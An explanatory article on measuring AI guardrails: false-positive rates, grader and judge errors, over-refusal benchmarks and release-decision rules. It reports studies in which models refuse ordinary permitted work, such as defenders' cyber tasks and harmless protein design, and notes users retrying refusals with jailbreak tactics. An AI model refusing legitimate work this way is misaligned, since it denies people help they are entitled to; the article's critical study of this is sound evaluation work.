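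The choice of harmless test requests greatly affects how disruptive a defence looks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested classifiers for cyberattack requests on several kinds of harmless data in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Some came from ordinary use, including user traffic with personal details removed, and some were "hard negatives", harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for attacks. Ho and colleagues warn that difficult cases like these can make a defence look more disruptive than it would be on typical traffic.

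An evaluator who knows how common each kind of request is can combine their false-positive rates into an overall rate. Suppose 1% of harmless traffic is security work, with a false-positive rate of 10%, and the other 99% has a false-positive rate of 0.02%. The overall rate is then about 0.12%. Calculating precision from the 10% or the 0.02% alone would give a very different result.

Refusals trained into a model can't be tested by running a separate filter in the background, but developers can test them by replaying old conversations. OpenAI removes the previous model's response from recent conversations, has the new model write its own, and looks for undesired behaviour. After release, OpenAI can check its forecasts against real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) lists about 700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, all from two weeks in March. If 1 in 10,000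 responses were harmful, a sample of that size would contain about 70 harmful responses, enough for a useful estimate if the grader can find them.

### When grading errors outnumber failures

A grader is also a classifier, so it has the same problem with rare events. Suppose 1 response in 10,000 is harmful and the grader is wrong about 1 in 100 responses of either kind. Out of a million responses, it would correctly flag 99 harmful ones and wrongly flag 9,999 harmless ones. The estimated rate of harmful responses would be 1.01%, about a hundred times the true rate. If a new model halved the true rate, the number of flagged responses would fall by only about 0.5%, and the evaluator would probably conclude that nothing had changed.

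Wrong labels limit how low a false-positive rate a test can measure. If 1 in 1,000 test items labeled harmless is harmful, a perfect guardrail will appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.1%, twice the flag rate of Cunningham and colleagues' final system. Human review helps, but people disagree about difficult cases. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

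*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses language models as judges to look for failures such as mishandled student safety, factual errors and excessive praise. The judges don't block anything, but their flags determine what analysts investigate. Over six months, the judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second judge did not confirm 94% of those flags. A vendor's upgrade to a judge model once cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the products hadn't become less accurate.

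The second judge could also have been wrong, so the 94% doesn't prove that those reports were false. The team got better evidence from 2,482 synthetic test cases, where it checked the flags using fixed rules and human review. Of 4,002 flags, 24 were correct, a precision of 0.6%.

The team chose the best judge model for each kind of failure. It also rewrote many of the instructions so that a response failed only if the problem was clear or affected the whole response, rather than for failing any single item in a checklist. For most kinds of failure, it ran the same judge up to five times and reported a failure only if every run agreed. After these changes, the judges raised 88 flags on the same cases, and 43 were correct, a precision of 48.9%.

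Requiring a judge's repeated runs to agree can easily hide real failures. If a judge catches a failure 95% of the time and its runs are independent, five runs will all catch it only 77% of the time. To guard against this, the team wrote 570 examples of severe failures, and the revised judges caught all of them. That result is reassuring for obvious failures but provides little evidence about moderate ones. Some kinds of failure had as few as 12 examples, and a judge that caught all 12 could still miss about a quarter of similar cases.

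The gain in precision is so large that it is probably mostly real, but its exact size is uncertain. The team tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases it used to measure the improvement, and people checked all the later flags by hand but only some of the earlier ones. Rohlfs and colleagues also say that requiring unanimous agreement would be wrong for a guardrail that protects users directly, because one lenient run is enough to let a case through.

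### When a flag only triggers a second check

Operators can reasonably reply that low precision is harmless if a flag only leads to another check, as in Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage systems. Suppose the invented service adds a second classifier that examines the 10,098 requests flagged each day and stops 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. It would stop 94 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Precision would rise from about 1% to 48%, while the share of all harmful requests blocked would fall from 99% to 94%.

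This assumes that the second classifier does as well on flagged requests as on ordinary ones. The first classifier has already wrongly flagged the harmless requests that reach the second, and the second may well make the same mistake. If it stopped 20% of them, it would block 2,000 harmless requests a day and precision would be only 4.5%.

A second check can also discard correct flags. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested language models as the last step in systems that detect attacks on computer networks. In one group of designs, adding a Gemini model reduced false alarms but cut the share of attacks detected from 53% to between 30% and 41%. Another design gave the model fewer false alarms to sort through and more evidence about each attack. In that design, Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 13.3 to 3.3 a day and kept all 25 attacks that the earlier stages had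 found. Because the test included only 25 attacks, the true rate at which the model discards real attacks could still be as high as about 11%. Even so, the contrast suggests that a second check works much better when it has more evidence than the original alert.

The check also can't take too much computation or staff time. Kramár and colleagues' combined system sends a prompt to a larger model only when the first classifier is unsure, which happens for about 8% of prompts, and this adds little computation. But if a person spent two minutes on each of the invented service's 10,098 daily flags, the operator would need about 42 full-time reviewers working every day to find 99 harmful requests. That much work may be justified for planned violence, but it would be hard to justify for insults.

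## What wrongful blocks cost ordinary users

A guardrail with a low average false-positive rate can still be almost useless to some honest users. In the earlier example, the overall rate is about 0.12%, but security workers, who send 1% of the harmless requests, get 83% of the wrongful blocks.

Wrongful blocks fall mostly on certain users because guardrails flag requests that resemble harmful ones. A malware analyst's routine questions often look like an attacker's, but a request for a birthday poem almost never does. Fable 5's biology safeguards at launch were an extreme case, since they covered most of what a biologist would ask.

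### Requests, sessions and users

Operators can count wrongful blocks per request, per session or per user, and the choice affects how good a guardrail looks. Suppose the invented service has 100,000 users who each send 10 requests a day, and its guardrail wrongly blocks about 10,000 of those million requests. The blocks could fall at random, or they could all fall on the same 2,000 people:

| | Blocks fall at random | Blocks fall on 2,000 people |
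|---|---|---|
| Requests wrongly blocked | 1% | 1% |
| Users blocked at least once in a day | 9.6% | 2% |
| Users blocked at least once in 30 days | 95% | 2% |
| Requests lost per day by a typical affected user | 1 in 10 | 5 in 10 |

The block rate per request is the same in both cases. The rate per user makes the concentrated blocks look better because they affect fewer people, but those people have half their requests blocked. The block rate for the worst-affected 1% of users could distinguish the two cases.

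The share of sessions with a wrongful block depends on how long the sessions are. If 1% of requests are wrongly blocked at random, a session of 5 requests has about a 5% chance of containing a block and a session of 50 has about a 39% chance. The share can therefore rise simply because people start using the model for longer tasks.

### Agents that take many steps

The longest sessions now belong to agents. The formula for an attacker's repeated attempts also gives the chance that a guardrail stops an agent at least once. With a false-positive rate of 0.5% per step and 200 independent steps, it is

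$$1 - (1-0.005)^{200} \approx 63\%$$

| False positives per step | 20 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.005% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

To keep the chance of a stop at 1% over 200 steps, a guardrail could wrongly block only about 1 step in 20,000. That is a tenth of the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported for ordinary traffic.

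But steps in the same task are rarely independent. Suppose 5% of an agent's tasks touch a sensitive subject and have a false-positive rate of 10% per step, while the rest have none. The average is still 0.5% per step, but the guardrail stops only about 5% of tasks instead of 63%. It stops practically every task on the sensitive subject, so people who work on that subject can't use the agent for that work.

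A block usually disrupts an AI agent's work more than a person's. In *RefusalBench*, a study of biology requests, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) point out that a refusal at any step of an automated protein-design process ends the whole process. They cite a test by another team in which three of six frontier models refused every protein-design task.

Resending a refused prompt may not help. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent thousands of harmless prompts to six current models and repeated each refused prompt four more times. For five of the models, only 9% to 15% of the repeated prompts got a mixture of refusals and answers, and for GPT-5.6 Sol the share was 1.9%. The exact shares are uncertain, because a looser rule for responses that the judges disagreed about raised the range to 21.8%–34.5%. Jordan still concludes that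 a first refusal is usually stable.

### Refusals in a cyber-defence competition

The best-known evidence on uneven refusals comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. They counted every refusal as a false positive because all the prompts came from defenders in a sanctioned event.

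The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, but the rate depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the prompts, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of other prompts, but the words alone don't explain the refusals. Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict which prompts would be refused. A program that used a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning reached an AUC of 0.83, while one that used only attack words and statements of authorisation reached 0.57, barely better than guessing.

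Students who said they were authorised, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending team, were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for everyone else. Their requests may have been riskier, so the researchers also had a model remove the claims of authorisation and leave the technical requests unchanged. The refusal rate for those tasks then fell to 13.7%. Part of that fall may be chance, because the paper describes rephrasing the prompts that models had refused, and some of those might have been answered on a second try without any changes.

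The study's highest refusal rate, 50%, was for prompts with both an attack word and a statement of authorisation. The published percentages imply that there were only about ten such prompts, so this figure is weak evidence.

A model can reasonably give an unverified statement little weight, since an attacker can type it too. Treating it as a sign of harm makes sense only if attackers use such statements more often than defenders do. The competition data can't show whether they do because it includes no prompts from attackers, but the results show that defenders can't rely on explaining themselves.

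### How far the competition results can be trusted

All three models date from 2024. The study also detected refusals by searching for phrases, some of which also appear in helpful answers. One search pattern was "potentially" followed by "harmful", "dangerous" or "malicious". A good answer about hardening a server could mention potentially malicious traffic, so the method may have overcounted refusals most in the tasks with the highest refusal rates.

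Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. The phrase search had flagged half of them, while the researchers considered 35% to be refusals. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are upper bounds, but their figures suggest something more complicated. With 80% agreement between the two methods, about 65 of the 100 flagged responses were real refusals, and so were about 5 of the 100 unflagged ones. If the same error rates held for all 2,390 prompts, the overall refusal rate would be

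$$0.122 \times 0.65 + 0.878 \times 0.05 \approx 12.3\%$$

which is almost exactly the published figure, because the extra refusals and the missed ones cancel out. For system hardening, the same correction gives about 31% instead of 43.8%. The gap between tasks would shrink but remain large.

Phrase searches can also overestimate or underestimate how often newer models refuse. Across all of Jordan's prompts, a search for typical refusal openings put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while two language-model judges put it at 20.9%. The search's figure was higher because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, which words its refusals more conversationally, the search's figure was 7.0% and the judges' was 11.5%.

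### Harmless biology and newer models

The most comparable results for 2026 models concern biology. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions with nearly the same wording but a different target: a human protein with no known security concern, a protein from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, or a toxin or other protein from a tightly controlled list. They sent the prompts to 19 models in May 2026, five times each. They also tested 15 plainly harmful prompts that every model should refuse.

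| Model | Human proteins refused | Controlled proteins refused | Plainly harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many of the harmless requests as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 already refused all the controlled-protein and plainly harmful requests, so the only possible gain was on the dangerous-pathogen requests, where refusals rose from 91.5% to 96.2%.

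The choice between Grok 4.20 and Opus 4.6 is less obvious. Grok refused far fewer harmless requests but let through 18.3% of requests about controlled proteins. It is debatable whether that counts against Grok, because these prompts described legitimate research and some may have deserved an answer. The two models scored the same on the plainly harmful prompts, but 15 prompts are probably too few to detect even a fairly large difference.

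As in the cyber study, refusal rates varied widely by task. Anthropic's four models together refused 10.1% of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of harmless requests to design an enzyme. A company could truthfully say that its model helps with most protein-structure work even if the model refuses most of an enzyme designer's harmless requests. The prompts come from templates and cover only protein design, so these rates don't apply to biology as a whole.

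### What over-refusal benchmarks measure

An over-refusal benchmark is a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. The evaluator sends every prompt to the model. A person or another model then marks each response as an answer or a refusal, and the score is the share of prompts refused. XSTest, the first benchmark of this kind, has 250 handwritten prompts in ten categories. OR-Bench, a later benchmark, has about 80,000 prompts.

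A model that never refuses anything would get a perfect score on these tests, so they need a matching set of harmful prompts. *BioTIER* (2026) includes both kinds in one benchmark, dividing its 542 biology prompts into ones to refuse and ones to permit.

The older tests no longer separate current models well. Jordan reports these refusal rates for six models, which do not include blocks by separate classifiers:

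| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 0% | 1.3% |
| OKTest | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| XSTest | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 6.2% | 32.8% |
| FalseReject | 15.2% | 45.2% |

Models differ little on XSTest, where the lowest rate is 1 refusal in 250 prompts and the highest is 7. They still differ widely on FalseReject and the hard part of OR-Bench.

The scores also depend on which layers are tested. On the hard OR-Bench prompts, Opus 5 wrote a refusal 6.2% of the time, and a separate classifier stopped another 17.4% of prompts, so a user would get no answer to 23.6% of them. An evaluator who tested the model without the classifier would miss about three quarters of those blocks.

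Even a benchmark that separates models well doesn't measure how often ordinary users are wrongly blocked. Its developers choose prompts that are likely to cause refusals, so its refusal rates are far higher than those in real traffic. A benchmark of single questions also leaves out long conversations, agents and the details that would make a person's purpose clear. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 0.4% of XSTest prompts, 3.8% of the harmless protein-design prompts and 27.1% of FalseReject prompts. None of these is the model's "real" false-positive rate. Measuring the rate for security analysts or nurses would require a test built from the requests that people in those jobs send.

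### Why harmless wording triggers refusals

Safety training shows a model harmful prompts paired with refusals, and the model also learns to refuse harmless prompts that resemble them. Lu and colleagues trained three small open models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful prompts. As training went on, the models refused more of both the harmful prompts and the harmless look-alikes. Two of the three ended up refusing more than 90% of the harmful prompts, but all three also refused more than 20% of the look-alikes.

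The explanation is roughly that training a model to refuse prompt $x$ changes its chance of refusing another prompt $x'$ in proportion to how similarly the two affect the model's parameters:

$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

Here $K$ measures that similarity, which was high between harmful prompts and their look-alikes and stayed high throughout training. Lu and colleagues therefore add an earlier stage that teaches the model to tell the two kinds apart, and report fewer wrongful refusals without much loss of safety. But that stage trains on XSTest's 250 prompts, so XSTest can't fairly measure the improvement.

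The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how often a model refuses harmless prompts. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divided each refusal into a stock phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help", and the reason that followed. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts after training on both parts and 71% after training on the reasons alone. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Kim and Kim think the repeated phrase encourages the model to refuse based on superficial features of a prompt. Their main tests used small open models and 256 safety examples. Larger safety datasets showed the same trend, but commercial models with much more training may behave differently.

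### Personas and unequal treatment

A model may also refuse more often when a prompt mentions a particular group. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 open models to take on 15 personas, such as a Black person, a Muslim or a person with no disability. They then asked the models to judge whether one sentence followed from another, how polite a text was, or how offensive it was.

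Averaged over the models and the two tasks about politeness and offensiveness, refusal rates were 14.7% for the Black persona, 12.3% for the white persona, about 8% for the Muslim and transgender personas, and a little over 4% for the man and the person with no disability. The high rate for the white persona suggests that mentioning race at all triggered many of the refusals.

Older models account for much of this difference. When the task was to judge offensiveness, Llama 2 13B refused 87.4% of the time, while Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1% and Qwen2.5 32B never refused. But Google's second-generation Gemma models refused more than its first-generation ones. The choice of model and task mattered more than the persona, and Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues think that earlier studies overestimated the effect of personas.

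The experiment also doesn't directly measure how models treat people from these groups. An instruction to answer as a Black person is different from a question from a Black user, and a model might reasonably refuse to play the part. To measure unequal treatment of users, an evaluator would have to compare similar requests from people who mention their own background in passing.

### How people react to a refusal

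People tend to dislike refusals, even when the alternative is a wrong answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated a series of 18 responses. They were most satisfied with correct answers, then with wrong answers, and least satisfied with refusals, although they recognised that the wrong answers were less accurate. When a system sometimes refused, they did not consider its other answers any more accurate.

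Explaining the refusals made people more satisfied when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. If that holds for safety refusals, a wrongful block does more harm to someone who has already had many. The usual cost formulas, which count every block equally, would then understate the harm to the worst-affected users. However, the refusals in this experiment were for lack of knowledge, and people may react differently when a refusal suggests that they have bad intentions.

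The way a model refuses also matters. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people found brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than ones that gave information or pointed elsewhere. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), researchers gave 480 people requests with an assigned motive, either innocent or malicious, and asked them to rate the responses. Partial answers, which gave general information but no details to act on, cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The assigned motive made almost no difference.

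User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether a refusal was right, since participants liked full answers best even when their assigned motive was malicious. The study's partial answers were deliberately vague, with no notice that anything was missing. Someone who gets such an answer may be happier but not know to look elsewhere. Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research had the same problem. Stating what a partial answer leaves out would avoid this, though users might like the answer less.

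### Leaving, retrying and switching

The effect of a refusal on what users do next is harder to measure, because users who get refused differ from those who don't. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, addresses this by using the randomness of language models. The same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so comparing the two groups of users gives an estimate of how the refusal itself affected whether they sent another message.

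Kireyev had enough data in 13 samples of public chat logs, each covering one model, to estimate precisely how a refusal affects whether users continue the conversation. A refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue in seven samples and had no clear effect in the other six. The largest drop was 17.4 points for the original GPT-4 from March 2023, and it fell to 9.8 points for the version released in January 2024.

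A simple comparison of refused and answered users would have been badly misleading for some models. Refused users of Koala 13B, an early open chatbot, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than answered users, but the adjustment reduced this gap to about 3 points, which could be due to chance. People who send risky prompts are apparently more likely to leave whatever the model does.

Others stay and try again. In a sample of risky conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of all follow-ups to a refusal were empty messages, which made the model try again and often produce the content it had just refused. Of the written follow-ups, 78% repeated or escalated the request, and 17.3% used tactics typical of jailbreaks, compared with 4.6% after the model had complied.

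These figures don't separate wrongful refusals from correct ones. Kireyev studied only conversations that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky, so some of the people who left or retried probably wanted something harmful. An operator might be pleased to lose those users but worried about losing the rest. Rewording is ambiguous too, because an honest user rephrasing a question can look the same in a log as an attacker adapting a prompt.

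None of these studies tracked whether users moved to another service, so they can't distinguish someone who switched to a less guarded model from someone who gave up. The best evidence of switching is Joseph Perla's remark to Axios about customers who wanted to rely less on Claude, but his routing company has an interest in customers using several models.

A biologist who finds Opus 4.7 unusable could easily switch to Mistral Large 3, which refused almost none of the harmless protein-design requests but also refused only 1 of 75 attempts with plainly harmful ones. If many users did this, the strictest guardrails would screen fewer requests. But Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also refused few harmless requests and still refused nearly all of the plainly harmful ones, so a user who leaves a strict model doesn't have to choose an unguarded one.

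### When the friction is worth it

Preventing a rare catastrophe justifies some inconvenience to users, and it even makes sense for that inconvenience to fall mostly on certain subjects. Suppose half of the invented service's 100 daily harmful requests concern a subject that makes up 1% of its traffic. Blocking that subject completely would stop 50 harmful requests and 9,950 harmless ones, or 199 wrongful blocks for each harm prevented. Blocking everything else would take about 19,800 wrongful blocks per harm prevented. Someone who considers a missed harm 999 times as bad as a wrongful block should therefore block the subject but not everything else, even though this would shut out everyone who works on that subject.

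Falling back to a weaker model can make wrongful blocks much less disruptive. An agent with a false-positive rate of 0.5% per step has a 63% chance of being stopped during 200 steps if each flag ends the task. If the developer has turned on the fallback, the task continues and the weaker model handles an average of one step in 200, which would hardly matter for most tasks.

Fallbacks and partial answers help least where wrongful blocks are concentrated. For an enzyme designer, the flagged steps may make up most of the work and also need the strongest model. A verification program or a more precise classifier helps that person more.

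The argument for friction also depends on it providing some protection. When refusals of harmless protein requests rose from 33.3% to 76.6% with Opus 4.7, block rates for the controlled proteins and the plainly harmful prompts were already at their maximum. Anthropic may have had in mind harder attacks than these prompts represent, but an operator that defends extra refusals as necessary for safety should be able to show a test in which they stopped harmful requests.

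## From separate measurements to a release decision

An evaluator may have a block rate, a false-positive rate, severity grades and results from adaptive attacks. Someone then has to decide whether to release the system, and these measures often support different decisions.

### Two guardrails with different strengths

Suppose 5 of the invented service's 100 daily harmful requests are severe, meaning a useful answer could lead to deaths. Suppose also that the operator has improved the lenient guardrail B so that it stops 95% of harmful requests instead of 90%.

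| | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 99 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Severe requests missed | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Other harmful requests missed | 0 of 95 | 5 of 95 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,999 | 500 |

A has the better block rate, but B stops every severe request and blocks a twentieth as many harmless ones. A would also score higher on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, with 99% accuracy against about 97.5% for B. On the service's own traffic, B is more accurate, at 99.95% against 99.0% for A.

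Five severe requests are too few to support a firm conclusion, so suppose a separate test with 300 severe requests shows the same pattern, with A missing 60 and B missing none. B's true miss rate for severe requests is then probably below 1%.

### One weighted score

The operator can convert everything into wrongful blocks, with separate weights for severe and other harms. If missing an ordinary harmful request is as bad as $M$ wrongful blocks and missing a severe one is as bad as $S$, the daily totals are

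$$\text{A} = 9{,}999 + S \qquad \text{B} = 500 + 5M$$

B has the lower total when $5M - S < 9{,}499$. If a severe miss is at least five times as bad as an ordinary one, the left side is zero or negative, so B has the lower total however bad a wrongful block is. If all missed harms count the same, A has the lower total when a miss is more than about 2,375 times as bad as a wrongful block.

| Ordinary miss ($M$) | Severe miss ($S$) | Total for A | Total for B |
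|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 999 | 10,998 | 5,495 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 19,999 | 50,500 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 109,999 | 50,500 |

A weighted score always produces a ranking, and it shows which disagreements about how bad each error is affect the result. Its main fault is that a strong result on one measure can offset an unacceptable result on another. In the second row, A ranks first although it misses one in five severe requests.

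*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) describes the same problem in software that reads invoices and bank statements. A program can have a low error rate per character and still misread 1,250.00 as 12,500.00. Lonkar therefore proposes limits on critical errors that a program must meet however well it performs on other measures.

A geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, falls further than an ordinary average when one score is low. For scores of 100, 100 and 20, the ordinary average is 73 and the geometric mean is 58. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) uses a geometric mean to rate agents, but also caps the final score below the level needed for release if evidence is missing or if certain failures occur, such as a prohibited use.

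The choice of formula can matter as much as the test results. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a tool for organising evidence under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It combines a safety score $s$ with a capability index $c$, and the user picks the weight $w$:

$$\text{score}(w) = s^{1-w}(100-c)^{w}$$

A model with a safety score of 90 and a capability index of 60 would get 90 at $w = 0$, 60 at $w = 0.5$ and 40 at $w = 1$. The dashboard also offers a worst-case setting, which takes the lowest score for each test item and then averages those scores. The average can therefore still be high when one item has a disastrous score, if many others have good ones.

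### A limit for each measure

An operator can instead reject any guardrail that breaks a fixed limit. Suppose the limits are a 1% miss rate for severe requests, a 10% miss rate for all harmful requests and a 0.1% false-positive rate. Guardrail A breaks two limits, and B meets all three. If the miss-rate limit for all harmful requests were 3%, both would fail.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends this approach for agents. It puts hard caps on catastrophic events and rule violations, then optimises task success, delay and cost within them. By its account, many teams accept a catastrophic failure rate of less than 0.1% on high-risk test scenarios. Under the rule of three, a team needs about 3,000 test runs without a catastrophic failure to show that its rate is that low.

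Lonkar would apply each limit to the upper end of the plausible range rather than to the observed rate. By that standard, B narrowly meets the 1% limit with 300 clean results but would fail with 200, because its miss rate could then be as high as 1.5%. This rule gives developers a reason to run larger tests.

Limits protect against the trade that made A look good, but somebody has to choose them. *AgentStripes* (2026) rates 30 software projects for AI agents using both weights and limits, and the researchers set the limits by their own judgement. Varying the weights and other scoring settings changed the final rating of at most one project, but varying the limits as well typically changed the ratings of ten.

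With hard limits, a near miss also counts as a complete failure, and a long list of limits can reject good systems by chance. If a sound guardrail has a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it will pass all of them only 36% of the time. It therefore makes sense to reserve hard limits for the few outcomes that would rule out a release on their own.

### Rejecting only what is clearly worse

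Evaluators can rule out some options without using weights or limits. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose guardrail C stops 94 harmful requests, including 4 of the 5 severe ones, and blocks 600 harmless requests. B dominates C, so nobody who accepts these measures has a reason to pick C. The options that no other option dominates form the Pareto frontier.

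Real updates can pass this test. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* scores 52 models separately on biology prompts they should refuse and ones they should answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of the dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% over about three months, after Google added refusals in its developer interface. This did not affect the model's answers to harmless prompts, so the later version dominates the earlier one on those two measures.

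Often, though, the comparison leaves the hard choice open. Neither A nor B dominates the other. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) tested five sets of rules for agents that use tools:

| Rules | Violations prevented | Tasks completed | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three most lenient sets | 0% | 35.6% | 0% |
| Stricter set | 59.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Strictest set | 68.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Every set is on the frontier. Moving from the stricter set to the strictest prevents 8 percentage points more violations but halves task completion. The choice is also less certain than it appears, because each set had only 45 runs, and the task was completed in 6 of them with the stricter set and 3 with the strictest.

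With more measures, one option is less likely to dominate another. If two options are equally likely to win on each independent measure, the chance that one wins on all of them is 25% with three measures and 0.2% with ten. Measuring a separate block rate for each of 20 kinds of harm would leave almost every guardrail on the frontier.

*A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes the same difficulty with a recommender system at Pinterest. After removing the dominated settings, the engineers still needed a rule for choosing among the rest. They considered only settings predicted to be no worse than the existing system on either goal, and chose a few for live tests. How well this rule would work for a guardrail depends on how good the existing guardrail is.

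The three methods work better together. The service can drop C because B dominates it, reject A because of its severe misses, and use weights only if several acceptable options remain. If B had also broken the limit for severe requests, a favourable weighted score would be a poor reason to release it.

### When developers optimise the figure

Developers have a reason to improve any published figure in the easiest way. If only the block rate counts, they can lower the threshold until the guardrail blocks nearly everything. A weighted score is harder to exploit but still has weaknesses. If every miss has a weight of 999, cutting A's false-positive rate from 1% to 0.9% would improve its total slightly more than fixing its one severe miss.

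Fixed limits encourage developers to stop improving a system once it passes. Developers can also rerun a noisy test until the system passes by chance. In a Pareto comparison, a vendor can keep a poor product from being dominated by adding a measure on which it happens to do well.

Lonkar recommends fixing the weights and limits before anyone sees the results. This prevents developers from choosing a rule that suits their system, but they can still train on the test. Testing on new harmful cases and recording every attempt would help with that.

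### What published evaluations report

A buyer can apply these rules only to published figures. In NVIDIA's test, the average response time rose from 0.91 to 1.44 seconds with all three guardrails, but the test left out false positives. Wang and colleagues report separate figures for security (successful attacks), efficiency (added delay and memory) and utility (harmless requests wrongly blocked).

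Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* leads with an average F1 score on three public test sets, followed by separate charts of recall, the share of safe content allowed, and delay. The company acknowledges that F1 doesn't show where errors come from, and advises buyers to favour whichever error does less harm to their product. The average weights each test set equally, so the 450 prompts in XSTest count as much as the 5,083 in ToxicChat. The company ran the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose models were among those tested, but says it did the analysis independently.

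A guardrail that does well on everything else can still be too slow to use. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured how much time guardrails for robots and similar systems added to each task. Matching fixed rules was nearly instant, and a single call to a specialised classifier took between 0.12 and 0.60 seconds. The slowest system, which had a language model reason about every action, added 22.81 seconds per task.

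None of these formats would reveal A's severe miss, because they count missed harms without grading their severity. A benchmark can account for severity through its choice of test cases. BioTIER, for example, has 249 prompts about the most dangerous information, which models should refuse to give anyone, and 149 about dual-use research, which verified researchers should be able to get help with. Its main safety score combines the two groups, so readers need the separate results as well.

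*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report results for each category of biological risk, along with false-positive rates. It also recommends assessing each major way of offering a model separately, since the same model may have different safeguards on a public website and in a program for vetted users. The paper sketches composite "safeguard levels" that would combine the results. These would be easier to use than a dozen figures, but they would need a rule for combining the figures, which would raise the problems described above.

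### A better detector may not make a safer system

Many of these figures describe a detector, while a release decision concerns the whole system. The difference matters most for agents, which can respond to a warning in many ways. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied guardrails that use a language model to predict the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. They compared agents with no predictions, agents that could ask for a prediction and were free to ignore it, and agents whose risky actions the guardrail blocked and sent back for revision.

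On digital office tasks, blocking raised the safety score for all four models. The scores run from 0 to 100:

| Model | Safety, no predictions | Safety, blocking | Completion, no predictions | Completion, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

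For Gemini, blocking was at least as good on both measures. Averaged over the models, however, blocking used 6.3 times as many tokens as working without predictions. Optional predictions were less useful, and the safety scores of Qwen and GLM fell when those models had access to them.

The results were worse in simulated household tasks. With blocking, the share of tasks that agents completed with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but fell for the other three models. Some of those drops were only one or two percentage points and may be due to chance, but GLM's was larger, from 28.3% to 21.2%.

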